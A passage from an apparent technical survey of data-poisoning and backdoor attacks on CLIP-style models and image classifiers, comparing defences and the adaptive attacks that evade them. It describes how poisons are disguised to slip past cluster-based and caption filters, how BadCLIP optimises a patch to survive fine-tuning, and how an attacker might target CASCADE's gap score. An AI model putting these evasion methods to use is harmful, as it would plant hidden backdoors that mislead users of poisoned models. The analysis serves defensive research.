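The slow pass has to be short. Yang and colleagues tested this with targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger. Without the slow pass, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, about what random selection would give. One pass reduced this to 0.09%, but with two passes it was 6.8%.

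Unlike the split, the separate training does not depend on a mismatch between image and caption. When the risky images and captions were left out of training, targeted poisoning succeeded for two of 16 pictures instead of none. Without the nearest neighbours, it succeeded for between two and four.

### Matching by optimal transport

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP compare one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind RVPT) instead compares regions of the image with individual words. Its method, OTCCLIP, otherwise follows RoCLIP. It keeps a pool of 10,000 captions and uses substitute captions on every second pass.

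Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move a set of weights from one place to another. Here the weights start on the image regions and end on the words. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between region u and word v, and $W_{uv}$ is the weight moved between them, the matching score is

$$1-\min_{W}\sum_{u,v}W_{uv}(1-S_{uv})$$

The regions have equal weights that sum to 1, and so do the words. An added entropy term makes the best plan faster to compute.

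Suppose an image has two regions, a deer and some snow, and a caption has the two words "deer" and "snow". Moving weight costs 0.2 from the deer to "deer", 0.3 from the snow to "snow", and 0.9 for either wrong match. The cheapest plan matches each region with its own word and costs 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so the score is 0.75. If the caption is "ripe banana" and every match costs 0.9, the score is 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

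Equal weights should limit the influence of a small patch. If the encoder divides the image into 49 regions and the patch affects only one, even a perfect match between that region and "banana" would raise the score by about 0.02. In practice, a patch can affect neighbouring regions, and a blended trigger affects every region.

OTCCLIP uses the same transport cost as a training loss to pull matching regions and words together. A second loss preserves relationships among the regions and among the words. These losses mainly improve accuracy. Removing either one left the success rate of targeted poisoning at 0%, but replacing the transport matching with ordinary CLIP matching raised it to 12.5% and reduced ImageNet accuracy from 10.5% to 8.6%.

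The defence thus relies mostly on the matching, which needs a visible mismatch between image and caption. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack that optimises the patch to fit the poisoned caption, as measured by their own transport score. The attack had a 0% success rate on both datasets, but they don't report how well the optimised patch worked against an undefended model.

### Attack success and the 0.5% limit

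In Yang and colleagues' own tests, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of nearly every attack to 0%. The highest rate was 5%, for a blended trigger on Visual Genome, a dataset of images with detailed descriptions. The tests used poisoning rates of 0.05% for patch triggers and 0.15% for other triggers. RoCLIP also stopped every attack on CC1M and CC3M, but targeted poisoning still succeeded 37.5% of the time on Visual Genome.

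Zhang and colleagues report weaker results for both at a higher poisoning rate. The table shows their attack success rates (%) on CC1M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.8 | 56.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Patch | 93.3 | 11.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean-label | 71.0 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blended | 99.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Warp | 97.4 | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0 |

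Huang and colleagues write that SafeCLIP is not robust above a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The claim comes from Yang and colleagues, who say in their appendix that SafeCLIP's first stages failed to separate most poisoned pairs at a rate "as high as 0.5%". Yet they also report that a patch attack on COCO had a 0% success rate against SafeCLIP at 0.5% poisoning. The attack may have been weak, since it succeeded only 31% of the time at 0.05% without any defence. They give no undefended result for 0.5%.

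The results on CC1M suggest that SafeCLIP still works fairly well at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues also tested backdoors on COCO at a stated rate of 5%. Against SafeCLIP, the blended trigger succeeded 37% of the time, while the other triggers succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The stated poisoning rates are doubtful, however. Without a defence, their patch attack on COCO succeeded 31.0% of the time, the same figure that Yang and colleagues report with a hundredth as much poisoned data. Three of the five undefended results for CC1M also match Yang and colleagues' results. Their paper gives the rate for targeted poisoning as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another.

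In a separate test on CC3M by Chen and colleagues, SafeCLIP's detector did not suddenly fail at the supposed limit of 0.5%. It caught between 55% and 88% of poisoned pairs at rates from 0.3% to 0.6%, so it missed some on both sides of that limit. For patches, the share caught rose from 72% at the lowest rate to 83% at the highest. Even catching 88% would leave about 2,000 poisoned pairs in CC3M at a rate of 0.5%.

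It also ranks pairs poorly at much lower poisoning rates. Huang and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.92 with 0.01% to 0.1% poisoning. SafeCLIP can start with a poor ranking because it initially needs only a small set of safe pairs. If the poisoned pairs were spread evenly over all but the safest 11.4% of the ranking, the AUROC would be 0.56, but the first safe set would contain no poison. By the end of 48 passes, the safe set covers about half of CC1M, so many poisoned pairs will enter it unless the ranking improves during training.

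### Accuracy after RoCLIP

Yang and colleagues criticise their own earlier method because it reduces accuracy by nearly ten percentage points. The table compares their results on CC3M with Zhang and colleagues' results on CC1M. Linear probing trains a new linear classifier on the frozen image encoder. All figures are percentages, and the averages cover the same ten image datasets.

| Test | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
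|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, ImageNet zero-shot | 19.4 | 5.8 | 18.2 | – |
| CC3M, average zero-shot | 17.6 | 7.9 | 18.6 | – |
| CC3M, average linear probe | 56.5 | 48.2 | 57.0 | – |
| CC1M, ImageNet zero-shot | 9.6 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| CC1M, average zero-shot | 10.4 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| CC1M, average linear probe | 48.8 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 56.7 |

RoCLIP clearly reduces zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but its effect on the image encoder is less certain. On CC1M, linear probing gave better results with RoCLIP than without a defence. Substitute captions may describe an image too vaguely for zero-shot classification but still help the encoder learn useful features.

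Part of RoCLIP's drop in performance on CC3M comes from shorter training. RoCLIP made 24 passes over the data, about half of them with substitute captions, while the other methods made 48. The comparison is therefore unequal, but a defender can't simply train for longer, because that also strengthens the attack.

Chen and colleagues found a similar loss in a model that already had high accuracy. Its ImageNet accuracy averaged 45.1% with RoCLIP and 58.9% without a defence. The researchers trained it for only ten passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.000001, apparently starting from the public CLIP model. The criticism therefore holds for zero-shot use, which is the main reason to train a CLIP model.

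Models trained with SafeCLIP were about as accurate as models trained without a defence, and their accuracy improved with longer training. After 64 passes over CC1M, their ImageNet accuracy was 12.6%, and both the patch attack and targeted poisoning still failed.

OTCCLIP's lead is less secure. Where the two papers report the same tests on CC1M, their accuracy figures for undefended CLIP and SafeCLIP are identical, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied Yang and colleagues' figures. OTCCLIP was trained for 32 passes and the earlier models for 48, so the lead isn't due to longer training, but other differences in the set-up could have contributed.

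### Semantic Shield

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP replace captions, and SafeCLIP selects which captions to use. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) keeps every pair but reduces the influence of those that fit badly. It first uses a language model, Vicuna, to list visual features one would expect from the caption, called knowledge elements. For a banana, these might be "yellow peel" and "curved shape". The method generates 25 for each caption or object category and keeps the five most similar to the image.

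Training then adds three things to the contrastive loss:

1. An alignment loss teaches the model which parts of an image match which knowledge elements.
2. An attention loss makes the image encoder pay less attention to parts that match none of them, such as a trigger patch.
3. A weight reduces the contrastive loss for images that match their knowledge elements poorly overall, such as the deer with the banana caption.

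The printed formula for the weight takes the highest match over all categories, not only the caption's. If the categories included deer, the patched deer image would keep a high weight. The weight works as Ishmam and Thomas describe only if it uses the caption's own elements.

Unlike the weight, the attention loss doesn't depend on a mismatch between image and caption, so it could still help with a clean-label poison. The patch on a real banana doesn't look like yellow peel, so the encoder should ignore it even though the caption is true. This argument is weaker for triggers that cover the whole image, and Ishmam and Thomas didn't test clean-label poisons.

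They trained on COCO with 0.01% of the data poisoned and measured how often the first caption retrieved for a triggered image was about the target. The table gives the percentages for a patch trigger and two nearly invisible triggers.

| Training | Patch | BPP | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.7 | 100 | 100 |
| CleanCLIP | 5.4 | 36.1 | 8.2 |
| Alignment loss only | 9.0 | 25.4 | 12.2 |
| Attention loss | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
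| Attention loss and weight | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The weight matters more than it appears to in the table. Without it, 36% of images with the BPP trigger still had a caption about the target among the first ten, compared with none when it was used.

Semantic Shield hardly affected ordinary retrieval on COCO. After the defence against the patch attack, the right caption was among the first ten for 79.5% of images, compared with 80.6% for a clean model. Ishmam and Thomas report no ImageNet accuracy, and their image encoder had already been trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, so their results can't be compared directly with those of SafeCLIP or OTCCLIP. They also warn that the method may fail on charts and other images without clear knowledge elements, and that an attacker could use the caption to attack the language model.

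### Combining a filter with regularisation

SafeCLIP's results on clean-label poisons are a good argument for combining the two kinds of defence. Its filter is nearly useless against them. Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.47 on a ResNet-50, as expected when the captions are true. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues put triggers on correctly captioned images of the target, and 94.5% of them were in the risky set, but so were almost 89% of all pairs. If 1,500 pairs were poisoned, about 80 of them were in the safe set, yet the attack success rate was 0% in linear probing.

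The filter was probably not what stopped the clean-label attack, because in Bansal and colleagues' control experiment the self-supervised loss stopped this kind of attack without any filtering. The loss did not stop the attacks with false captions. A filter based on mismatch can therefore deal with many of the poisoned pairs with false captions, while regularisation is the defence against those whose captions are true.

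The combination also makes the filter's mistakes less harmful. An ordinary filter that rejected 89% of CC1M would leave too little data to train a good model. SafeCLIP still uses the rejected images and captions to train each encoder, and it can accept the pairs later.

Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the data with their own detector and then applying a robust training method to both parts. Their detector doesn't need a mismatch between image and caption, and with a ResNet-50 its AUROC against clean-label poisons was 0.97. It could therefore give SafeCLIP a safer starting set against an attack that SafeCLIP's own filter misses.

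Changing which images and captions are matched is less effective against an optimised trigger. When Chen and colleagues tested RoCLIP against BadCLIP, the attack succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with less than 6% for each of the other eight attacks. BadCLIP's trigger moves the image's embedding towards the target, so the most similar caption in the pool may already be the one the attacker wants.

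## Poisons that imitate natural data and escape filters

A filter works only if poisoned pairs differ from benign ones in the quantity it measures. An attacker who knows that quantity can try to craft poisoned pairs with similar values to benign ones. This usually weakens the attack, because the model often learns the trigger from the same regularities that make poisoned data detectable.

### Separate clusters in a classifier's features

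Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers. In a backdoored classifier's internal features (the activations of its last hidden layer), the poisoned images of the target class usually form one cluster and the clean images another. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examined four filters that depend on this separation. Each trains a classifier on the untrusted data and analyses its features one class at a time.

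**Spectral signatures**, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most. With $f(x_i)$ for the features of image $x_i$, μ for the class average and v for a vector of length one in that direction, the spectral score is

$$s_i=\langle f(x_i)-\mu,\,v\rangle^2$$

The filter removes the images with the highest scores.

Suppose a class contains 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones. The clean features have a variance of 1 in most directions and 2 in one natural direction, such as light against dark backgrounds. If the trigger shifts the poisoned features by 10 in some other direction, the variance in that direction rises to 3.8, so v points along it. The poisoned images then have an average score of about 95, compared with about 1 for the clean ones. If the trigger shifts the features by only 3, the variance in its direction is 1.25.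 The vector v then follows the backgrounds, and the score says nothing about the trigger. (The numbers are invented.)

**Activation clustering** splits the features of each class into two clusters and removes the smaller one if it falls below a size threshold, here 35% of the class. **SCAn** tests whether two groups explain the features of a class much better than one.

SPECTRE estimates how clean features vary and rescales them to vary equally in every direction. In the example, this would remove the background direction's advantage, so even a shift of 3 would stand out.

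### How to remove the separation

An ordinary backdoored classifier can rely on the trigger alone, because every training image with the trigger has the target label. Qi and colleagues add more images with the trigger but keep their correct labels, so a rule such as "this pattern means aeroplane" no longer fits the data. The model has to combine the trigger with the image's content, so the features of poisoned images stay closer to those of clean images.

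The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts faint or partial versions of the trigger on the training images, varies them from image to image, and uses the full trigger only on test images. The variation also keeps the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster.

Qi and colleagues built one attack of this kind with patches and another with a blended image. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, or 0.3% of the data. The table gives the percentage of these images each filter caught, followed by the attack success rate after retraining on the remaining data.

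| Filter | Ordinary patch | Adaptive patch | Ordinary blend | Adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9 | – / 97.5 | – / 89.0 | – / 76.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 / 1.3 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 13.3 / 62.0 |
| Activation clustering | 100 / 1.1 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 76.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 / 1.0 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 78.2 |
| SPECTRE | 100 / 0.8 | 0 / 94.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 6.9 / 69.0 |

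Each of the four filters stopped the ordinary patch attack but failed to stop the adaptive one. The results for the blended attacks are less clear because activation clustering and SCAn missed even the ordinary version. SPECTRE's results are the best evidence that the disguise works, because SPECTRE caught nearly all the poisoned images in each of six ordinary attacks.

The filters failed even though the conditions favoured them. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE used the true number of poisons to set how many images to remove, but a real defender wouldn't know that number. Qi and colleagues also trained each classifier with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the filter.

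The two patch attacks use different patterns, but a control experiment shows that this is not the main cause of the gap between them. SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the poisons when Qi and colleagues used the adaptive attack's own patches without the correctly labelled images, and none when they included those images. Including them lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 98.8%.

### How much disguise an attack can afford

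For the blended attack, Qi and colleagues kept the 150 mislabelled images and varied the number of correctly labelled ones. All results are percentages.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | ASR without a filter | Poisons caught by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 83.9 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 0 | 78.2 |
| 300 | 65.6 | 0 | 57.9 |
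| 450 | 56.5 | 0 | 62.8 |

With too few of these images SPECTRE catches the poison, and with too many the backdoor is weak. The best compromise is at around 200, where the attacker gives up about 15 points of undefended success. (In the last three rows SPECTRE caught nothing, so the differences between the two success rates, up to eight points, reflect variation between training runs and the few clean images that it removed.)

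The disguise needs both the correctly labelled images and a trigger that differs between training and testing. When the attack used those images but kept the same trigger, it succeeded 52.1% of the time without a defence and 32.5% of the time with SPECTRE. Poisoning fewer images does not replace the disguise, since SPECTRE caught 84% of the poisons in an ordinary blended attack that used only 50.

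Detection improved considerably when Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images towards 1,000, because the model learned a strong response to the trigger despite the correctly labelled images. An attacker therefore can't make up for a weak trigger just by adding more poison.

The results vary with the dataset and the model. On a traffic-sign dataset, the adaptive patch attack succeeded 63.1% of the time without a defence, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary patch. Spectral signatures caught 74.4% of the adaptive attack's poisons but also discarded a quarter of the clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network instead of a ResNet-20, spectral signatures caught more than half of the poisons in both adaptive attacks, while the other three filters caught none.

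Qi and colleagues also tried defences that don't rely on finding clusters. One of them, neural attention distillation, fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses it to retrain the original. It reduced the success rate of the adaptive blend attack to 9.5% and that of the adaptive patch attack to 19.5%, compared with 4.9% and 3.1% for the ordinary versions, so evading one family of filters gave the attacks only limited protection against fine-tuning. The defence also lowered accuracy from about 91.5% to 81%.

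### What newer filters achieve

One response is to strengthen the model's reaction to the backdoor before filtering the data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) does this with a filter called HARVEY. It starts with the half of the data that has the lowest loss, where poisoned images are likely to be over-represented. Over 20 rounds, it trains a reference model on the most suspicious images and makes it unlearn the rest, so that the model learns the backdoor but performs poorly on everything else.

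HARVEY then scores each image by its reverse cross-entropy. If the reference model gives the image's label the probability p, the score is

$$C\,(1-p)$$

where C is a constant. The threshold is C/2, so HARVEY flags an image when the reference model gives its label a probability above one half. A reference model from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary images, then rescues benign images of the target class that the filter has flagged by mistake.

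On CIFAR-10, HARVEY caught at least 98.5% of the poisoned images in each of six attacks, and the attack success rate was below 2% after retraining. Against a clean-label attack on a ResNet-18, it caught 99.9% of the poisoned images and reduced the success rate from 100% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell by less than one point. About 40% of the images it flagged in this test were benign.

The six attacks don't include those of Qi and colleagues, which use far less poison. In the main tests, Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the data, or half of the target class for the clean-label attack. Even if all 150 poisoned images fell in the first half, they would make up only 0.6% of it, so the reference model would start by learning mostly benign images. The correctly labelled images with triggers also make the backdoor harder to learn. When Qi and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) on their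 adaptive attacks, none of the images it isolated for their low loss were mislabelled poisons.

Another response uses known examples of the poison. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an expert has inspected a few training images and confirmed 20 as clean and two as poisoned. SAGE compares every other image with these 22, using an encoder trained on a separate dataset. Each confirmed image receives a weight that increases steeply with its similarity to the image being checked, and SAGE removes that image if the two poisons have at least half of the total weight.

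The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images. Narcissus optimises the trigger, while the three versions of Wicked Oddities use ordinary triggers but choose which images of the target class to poison. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, after filtering and retraining.

| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
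|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| Wicked Oddities, blend | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 10.2 | 46.2 |
| Wicked Oddities, stripes | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 7.2 | 34.0 |

FLARE, which combines features from all layers, had the lowest attack success rates overall, but it discarded so much clean data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. SAGE kept accuracy at 93% or higher, but the backdoor often still worked. SPECTRE's effectiveness depended heavily on the attack. It caught every poison in the clean-label attack that Qi and colleagues tried, but barely affected the patch version of Wicked Oddities.

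The two confirmed poisons may be hard to find. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert would have to inspect 200 images on average to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this type, which would raise the number of images to about 1,400. In a dataset of 3 million pairs with 1,500 poisons, even a perfect inspector would have to check about 4,000 pairs. Han and colleagues also point out that an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another, which would make each one somewhat less effective, but they did not test this.

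### True captions in image-text data

In image-text data, the simplest poisons that look natural are clean-label ones, such as a photo of a banana with the trigger added and its true caption kept. The image and caption match, and the captions don't follow a template. An attacker who buys expired domains can create these poisons by supplying a banana photo with the trigger for each caption about bananas.

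The table gives the AUROC of several filters against clean-label poisons in CC3M. Huang and colleagues used a patch trigger, poisoned 0.07% of the pairs and tested two image encoders. Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and report a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

| Filter | Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL (training loss) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
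| Cognitive Distillation | 0.49 | 0.50 | – |
| SafeCLIP's detector | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| CLIPScore | – | – | 0.79 |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 0.97 | 0.69 | – |
| DAO (isolation) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| CASCADE | – | – | 0.95 |

Training loss does little to identify poisons that imitate natural data. When Bansal and colleagues tested ABL, which uses training loss to find poisoned pairs, on their clean-label attack, it caught 3 of the 1,500. The model can match these images to their captions by recognising the banana, so their loss should be similar to that of any other captioned picture of a banana.

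Cognitive Distillation, which looks for small decisive parts of an image, had an AUROC of 0.97 on a ResNet-50 when patched images had false captions but only 0.49 when the captions were true. Huang and colleagues suggest that templated captions give the model one strong keyword to learn, whereas natural captions are too varied to do so. The drop could also be partly because the model recognises the banana, so the patch is no longer the only part of the image that matters.

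CLIPScore's AUROC of 0.79 is well below the 0.996 it reached for a patch with false captions, but it is surprisingly high for pairs whose captions are true. The trigger may lower the similarity between image and caption by hiding part of the picture or by shifting the encoder's output away from what the caption describes. If Chen and colleagues followed the standard clean-label attack on classifiers, they also distorted each image to make its real content harder to recognise, which would lower the similarity too. CLIPScore would still have had to flag 40% of the benign pairs to catch every poisoned one.

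CASCADE does better because its second stage compares captions with one another, and all the poisoned captions mention the same object, a banana. The attack success rate was 36.7% after filtering with the first stage alone and 0.84% after filtering with both. CASCADE probably also discards many benign pairs about bananas, and accuracy after filtering was 55.1%, the lowest for any of the nine attacks.

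These clean-label results may be unreliable. The second stage needs a reference set of mostly poisoned pairs, which should be hard to assemble when the captions are true. Chen and colleagues report the set's purity for the other eight attacks but not for this one. Their attack success rate without a defence, 83.58%, matches Bansal and colleagues' figure to two decimal places, even though Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch with 1,500 poisoned pairs. A poisoning rate of 0.5% would require about 16,500 pairs whose images really show bananas, and CC3M may not contain that many.

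### Why isolation still works on one encoder

DAO can detect the triggered banana images even without a mismatch between image and caption, as long as the encoder has moved them away from other images. On the ResNet-50, the backdoor worked on 95% of triggered images before filtering. After Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of the data that DAO ranked highest and retrained, the success rate fell to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 17.1% to 16.7%.

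This outcome is better than the AUROC alone would suggest. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of the pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.07% is about 1,600 poisoned pairs. If the detector had ranked 94% of them above every benign pair and scattered the rest evenly among the benign pairs, its AUROC would be 0.97 and nearly 90 would remain after filtering. That is more than the 75 pairs with false captions that were enough for Bansal and colleagues to plant a backdoor. Clean-label attacks evidently need more pairs, which makes a filter's mistakes less dangerous.

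With ViT-B/16, DAO's AUROC was only 0.71, but the attack succeeded on just 19% of triggered images. This fits the earlier suggestion that triggered images are less isolated when the transformer has barely learned the trigger.

But a strong backdoor can be harder to detect than a weak one. On the same transformer, DAO's AUROC was 0.96 for a warp that succeeded 12% of the time and 0.85 for a blended image that succeeded 96% of the time. A defender therefore can't assume that the poisons a filter misses are harmless.

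Huang and colleagues recommend using a ResNet-50 for detection, whatever model the defender wants to train. This would avoid the transformer's poor detection results, but it could fail if an attacker found a trigger that transformers learn easily and ResNets don't, a possibility their experiments don't rule out.

### An attack designed against CASCADE

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own filter by trying to weaken the two signals it uses, the mismatch between image and caption and the resemblance between poisoned captions.

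To reduce the mismatch, they optimised a faint trigger pattern so that CLIP places any image with it close to captions about the target. A photo of a deer with this pattern still looks like a deer to a person, but its embedding is fairly close to that of "a photo of a banana". To make the captions less alike, they either paraphrased the templates or replaced them with independently written descriptions of the target.

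The table compares the three versions of this attack with the average over the nine standard attacks. All values except the AUROC are percentages.

| Attack | AUROC | False positive rate at full recall | ASR without a filter | ASR after CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine standard attacks | 0.987 | 5.8 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Trigger with the target's meaning | 0.958 | 8.8 | 90.3 | 8.5 |
| The same, with paraphrased captions | 0.948 | 11.0 | 82.4 | 9.6 |
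| The same, with independent descriptions | 0.939 | 11.4 | 78.7 | 11.0 |

CASCADE still ranks most poisoned pairs correctly, and accuracy after filtering was at least 57.4% in all three tests. But an attack success rate of 11% is a serious weakness if the attacker can try more than once. With ten different pictures, the chance that at least one works would be about 69%, assuming the attempts are independent.

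CASCADE detected seven of the nine standard attacks almost perfectly, so the first row is not a like-for-like baseline. Against BadCLIP, which also optimises its trigger, CASCADE's AUROC was 0.936, slightly lower than for any of the adaptive attacks, and its false positive rate was higher, at 15.4%. Yet BadCLIP's success rate after filtering was only 0.26%. Judged by AUROC and false positive rate, the adaptive attacks were no better hidden than BadCLIP, but much more of their effect remained after filtering.

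Some of that effect may not come from poisoned pairs. A pattern that makes CLIP embed any image near captions about bananas could also fool a model never trained on poisoned pairs. The filtered models apparently started from the public CLIP, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same patterns fool a clean model. If they fooled a clean model 8% of the time, the filter would have removed nearly the whole backdoor, and a better filter couldn't reduce the attack's success rate much further.

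### The attack that remains untested

The adaptive trigger targets only part of what CASCADE's first stage measures. That stage scores each image by a gap that also depends on the caption embedding generated for it. Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger against CLIP's encoders but not against the captioning model. They suggest that the first stage still works because bringing an image closer to the target's captions doesn't necessarily close the gap.

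In the earlier invented example, the patched deer had a similarity of 0.30 to the generated caption and 0.10 to the banana caption, a gap of 0.20. The adaptive trigger might raise the similarity to the banana caption to 0.25 and to the generated caption to 0.33, leaving a gap of 0.08. An attacker who optimised the gap itself might reach 0.26 for the generated caption and 0.25 for the banana caption, and that gap of 0.01 would look like that of an accurately captioned photograph.

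Such an attack could do more damage than we would estimate from the first-stage numbers alone, because poisoned pairs that passed the first stage this way would never reach the caption test. They could all have the same caption and remain in the dataset.

The attacker would need to know, or guess, which captioning model the defender uses. Chen and colleagues tested five public ones against four standard attacks and found an attack success rate of 0% in every case, so a defender could choose any of the five and keep the choice secret. An attacker could respond by optimising the trigger against several captioning models at once, as attackers on other models often do, but this would make the trigger harder to construct. The 11% figure describes an attack on CLIP's similarity scores, and the worst that an informed attacker could do to CASCADE will remain unknown until someone tests it.

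### The price of stealth

In the adaptive test, using independent descriptions instead of templated captions lowered the attack's undefended success rate by 11.6 points and raised its success rate after filtering by only 2.5. An attacker who wanted the highest expected success rate would therefore use the optimised trigger with templated captions unless the chance of facing CASCADE were above about 82%.

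Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to varied captions, which give the model a weaker and less consistent signal. A description of a cat may mention fur, which also fits a dog, so the caption associates the trigger less strongly with one class. The same vagueness makes it harder for the filter to recognise the caption as part of a group.

However, stealth does not always reduce an attack's success this much. The adaptive patch on CIFAR-10 lost about one point of success and escaped all four cluster-based filters almost completely. This was possible because the attacker could hide a weak trigger in the training data and use a stronger one at test time. A filter has access only to the training data, so it cannot directly measure how strong the final trigger will be.

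It is unclear how well this approach would carry over to CLIP, since neither Huang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested it. In CLIP, pictures with the trigger and their true captions would take the place of the correctly labelled images. These might keep the patched deer closer to other deer and so make isolation harder to detect. But a clean reference encoder would still score the deer with a caption about bananas as a bad match. To hide from both filters, the attacker would also need true captions or a trigger with the target's meaning, and each addition could weaken the backdoor further.

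## Triggers built to survive fine-tuning

The 2026 survey claims that attackers who know the defence can evade filters more easily than they can evade defences that change the representation. The attacks in the previous section targeted filters, so they test only half of that claim. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) targets fine-tuning instead, using a trigger designed to keep working after a defender has retrained the model on clean pairs.

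### Placing triggered images among real ones

In a poisoned model, images with an ordinary patch trigger form their own cluster, which Xun and colleagues call a pseudo-semantic cluster. Clean images don't depend on this cluster, so fine-tuning can break it up with little harm to the model's other abilities.

BadCLIP avoids creating a separate cluster by designing the patch before poisoning anything. The attacker takes a clean CLIP, freezes its weights and adjusts the pixels of the patch so that any image containing it moves in three ways:

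1. towards the embeddings of natural captions about the target, such as "bananas on a tree";
2. towards the embeddings of real photos of the target;
3. away from the embeddings of unaltered images of other classes.

The attacker then puts the finished patch on training images, gives them natural captions about bananas and trains the model as usual.

Liang and colleagues justify this design with Bayes' rule. They treat pretraining, poisoning and clean fine-tuning as three successive updates to a probability distribution over the model's weights. Fine-tuning undoes the poisoning only to the extent that the clean data contradict the poisoned data, so an attacker should make poisoned images resemble clean images of the target. The attacker can't see the defender's clean data, but a defender who wants to preserve accuracy has to use data similar to the original training set. Real banana photos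 from a public dataset are therefore a good substitute.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack needs a similarity of 0.30 between the patched deer and the banana caption. With an ordinary patch the similarity starts at 0.10, so poisoning has to add 0.20 by changing the weights. An optimised patch might reach 0.25 by itself, so poisoning would have to add only 0.05, and fine-tuning would have much less to undo. Fine-tuning on real bananas also trains the encoder to keep banana-like features close to banana captions, and the optimised patch imitates those features.

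There is some evidence that poisoned encoders place triggered images close to real photos of bananas. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained new linear classifiers on ImageNet photos, using frozen encoders from several poisoned models. An ordinary patch then succeeded 0.19% of the time, compared with 76% for BadCLIP's patch. The new classifiers learned from labelled photos without captions, so BadCLIP's triggered images must lie close to the banana photos themselves. This contrast may hold only for backdoors planted by brief fine-tuning, since an ordinary patch still worked in the same kind of test on the model that Bansal and colleagues poisoned from scratch.

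### Why counterfactual captions might help

Xun and colleagues tested BadCLIP in the same way as their other attacks, with 500,000 clean pairs for the defender. All values are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Target among the ten most likely classes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.27 | 99.83 | 58.77 |
| Contrastive loss only | 96.22 | 99.37 | 54.05 |
| CleanCLIP | 69.87 | 91.96 | 52.61 |
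| CleanerCLIP | 17.85 | 28.08 | 51.29 |

CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch to 1.88% in the same experiments, so BadCLIP's design clearly makes a difference. CleanCLIP makes the encoders less sensitive to surface changes, which works against a trigger that resembles surface noise. But BadCLIP's patch produces the features of a banana, which the encoder must keep to recognise real bananas.

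CleanerCLIP's counterfactual captions change the meaning as well, which Xun and colleagues credit for its better result.

They don't show how this weakens the trigger. If one caption in a thousand mentions bananas, only about three of the 3,000 captions they altered in each pass against BadCLIP would mention them, so a more general effect seems more likely. The altered captions are still partly right, so the model has to learn that a partial match isn't enough. A picture of a deer with the trigger patch matches a banana caption only through the patch, because the rest of the picture shows a deer. Training against partial matches could therefore weaken the trigger even if no altered caption mentioned a banana.

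In these tests, 50 altered captions in each pass were enough for an ordinary patch, but BadCLIP required 2,000 to 3,000. Xun and colleagues chose the number knowing which attack they faced, which a real defender wouldn't know. This is a small advantage because going from 50 to 3,000 lowered accuracy only from 51.53% to 51.29%, so a defender could always use the larger number.

In a later test, Liang and colleagues ran CleanerCLIP with 200 altered captions in each pass and 100,000 clean pairs. BadCLIP's success rate fell to 1.61%, but an ordinary patch still succeeded 38.77% of the time. Xun and colleagues had found BadCLIP harder to remove than the patch, though they gave CleanerCLIP more altered captions and more clean data. In both tests, CleanerCLIP worked much better than CleanCLIP against BadCLIP, but neither test shows why.

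### Filters and fine-tuning against BadCLIP

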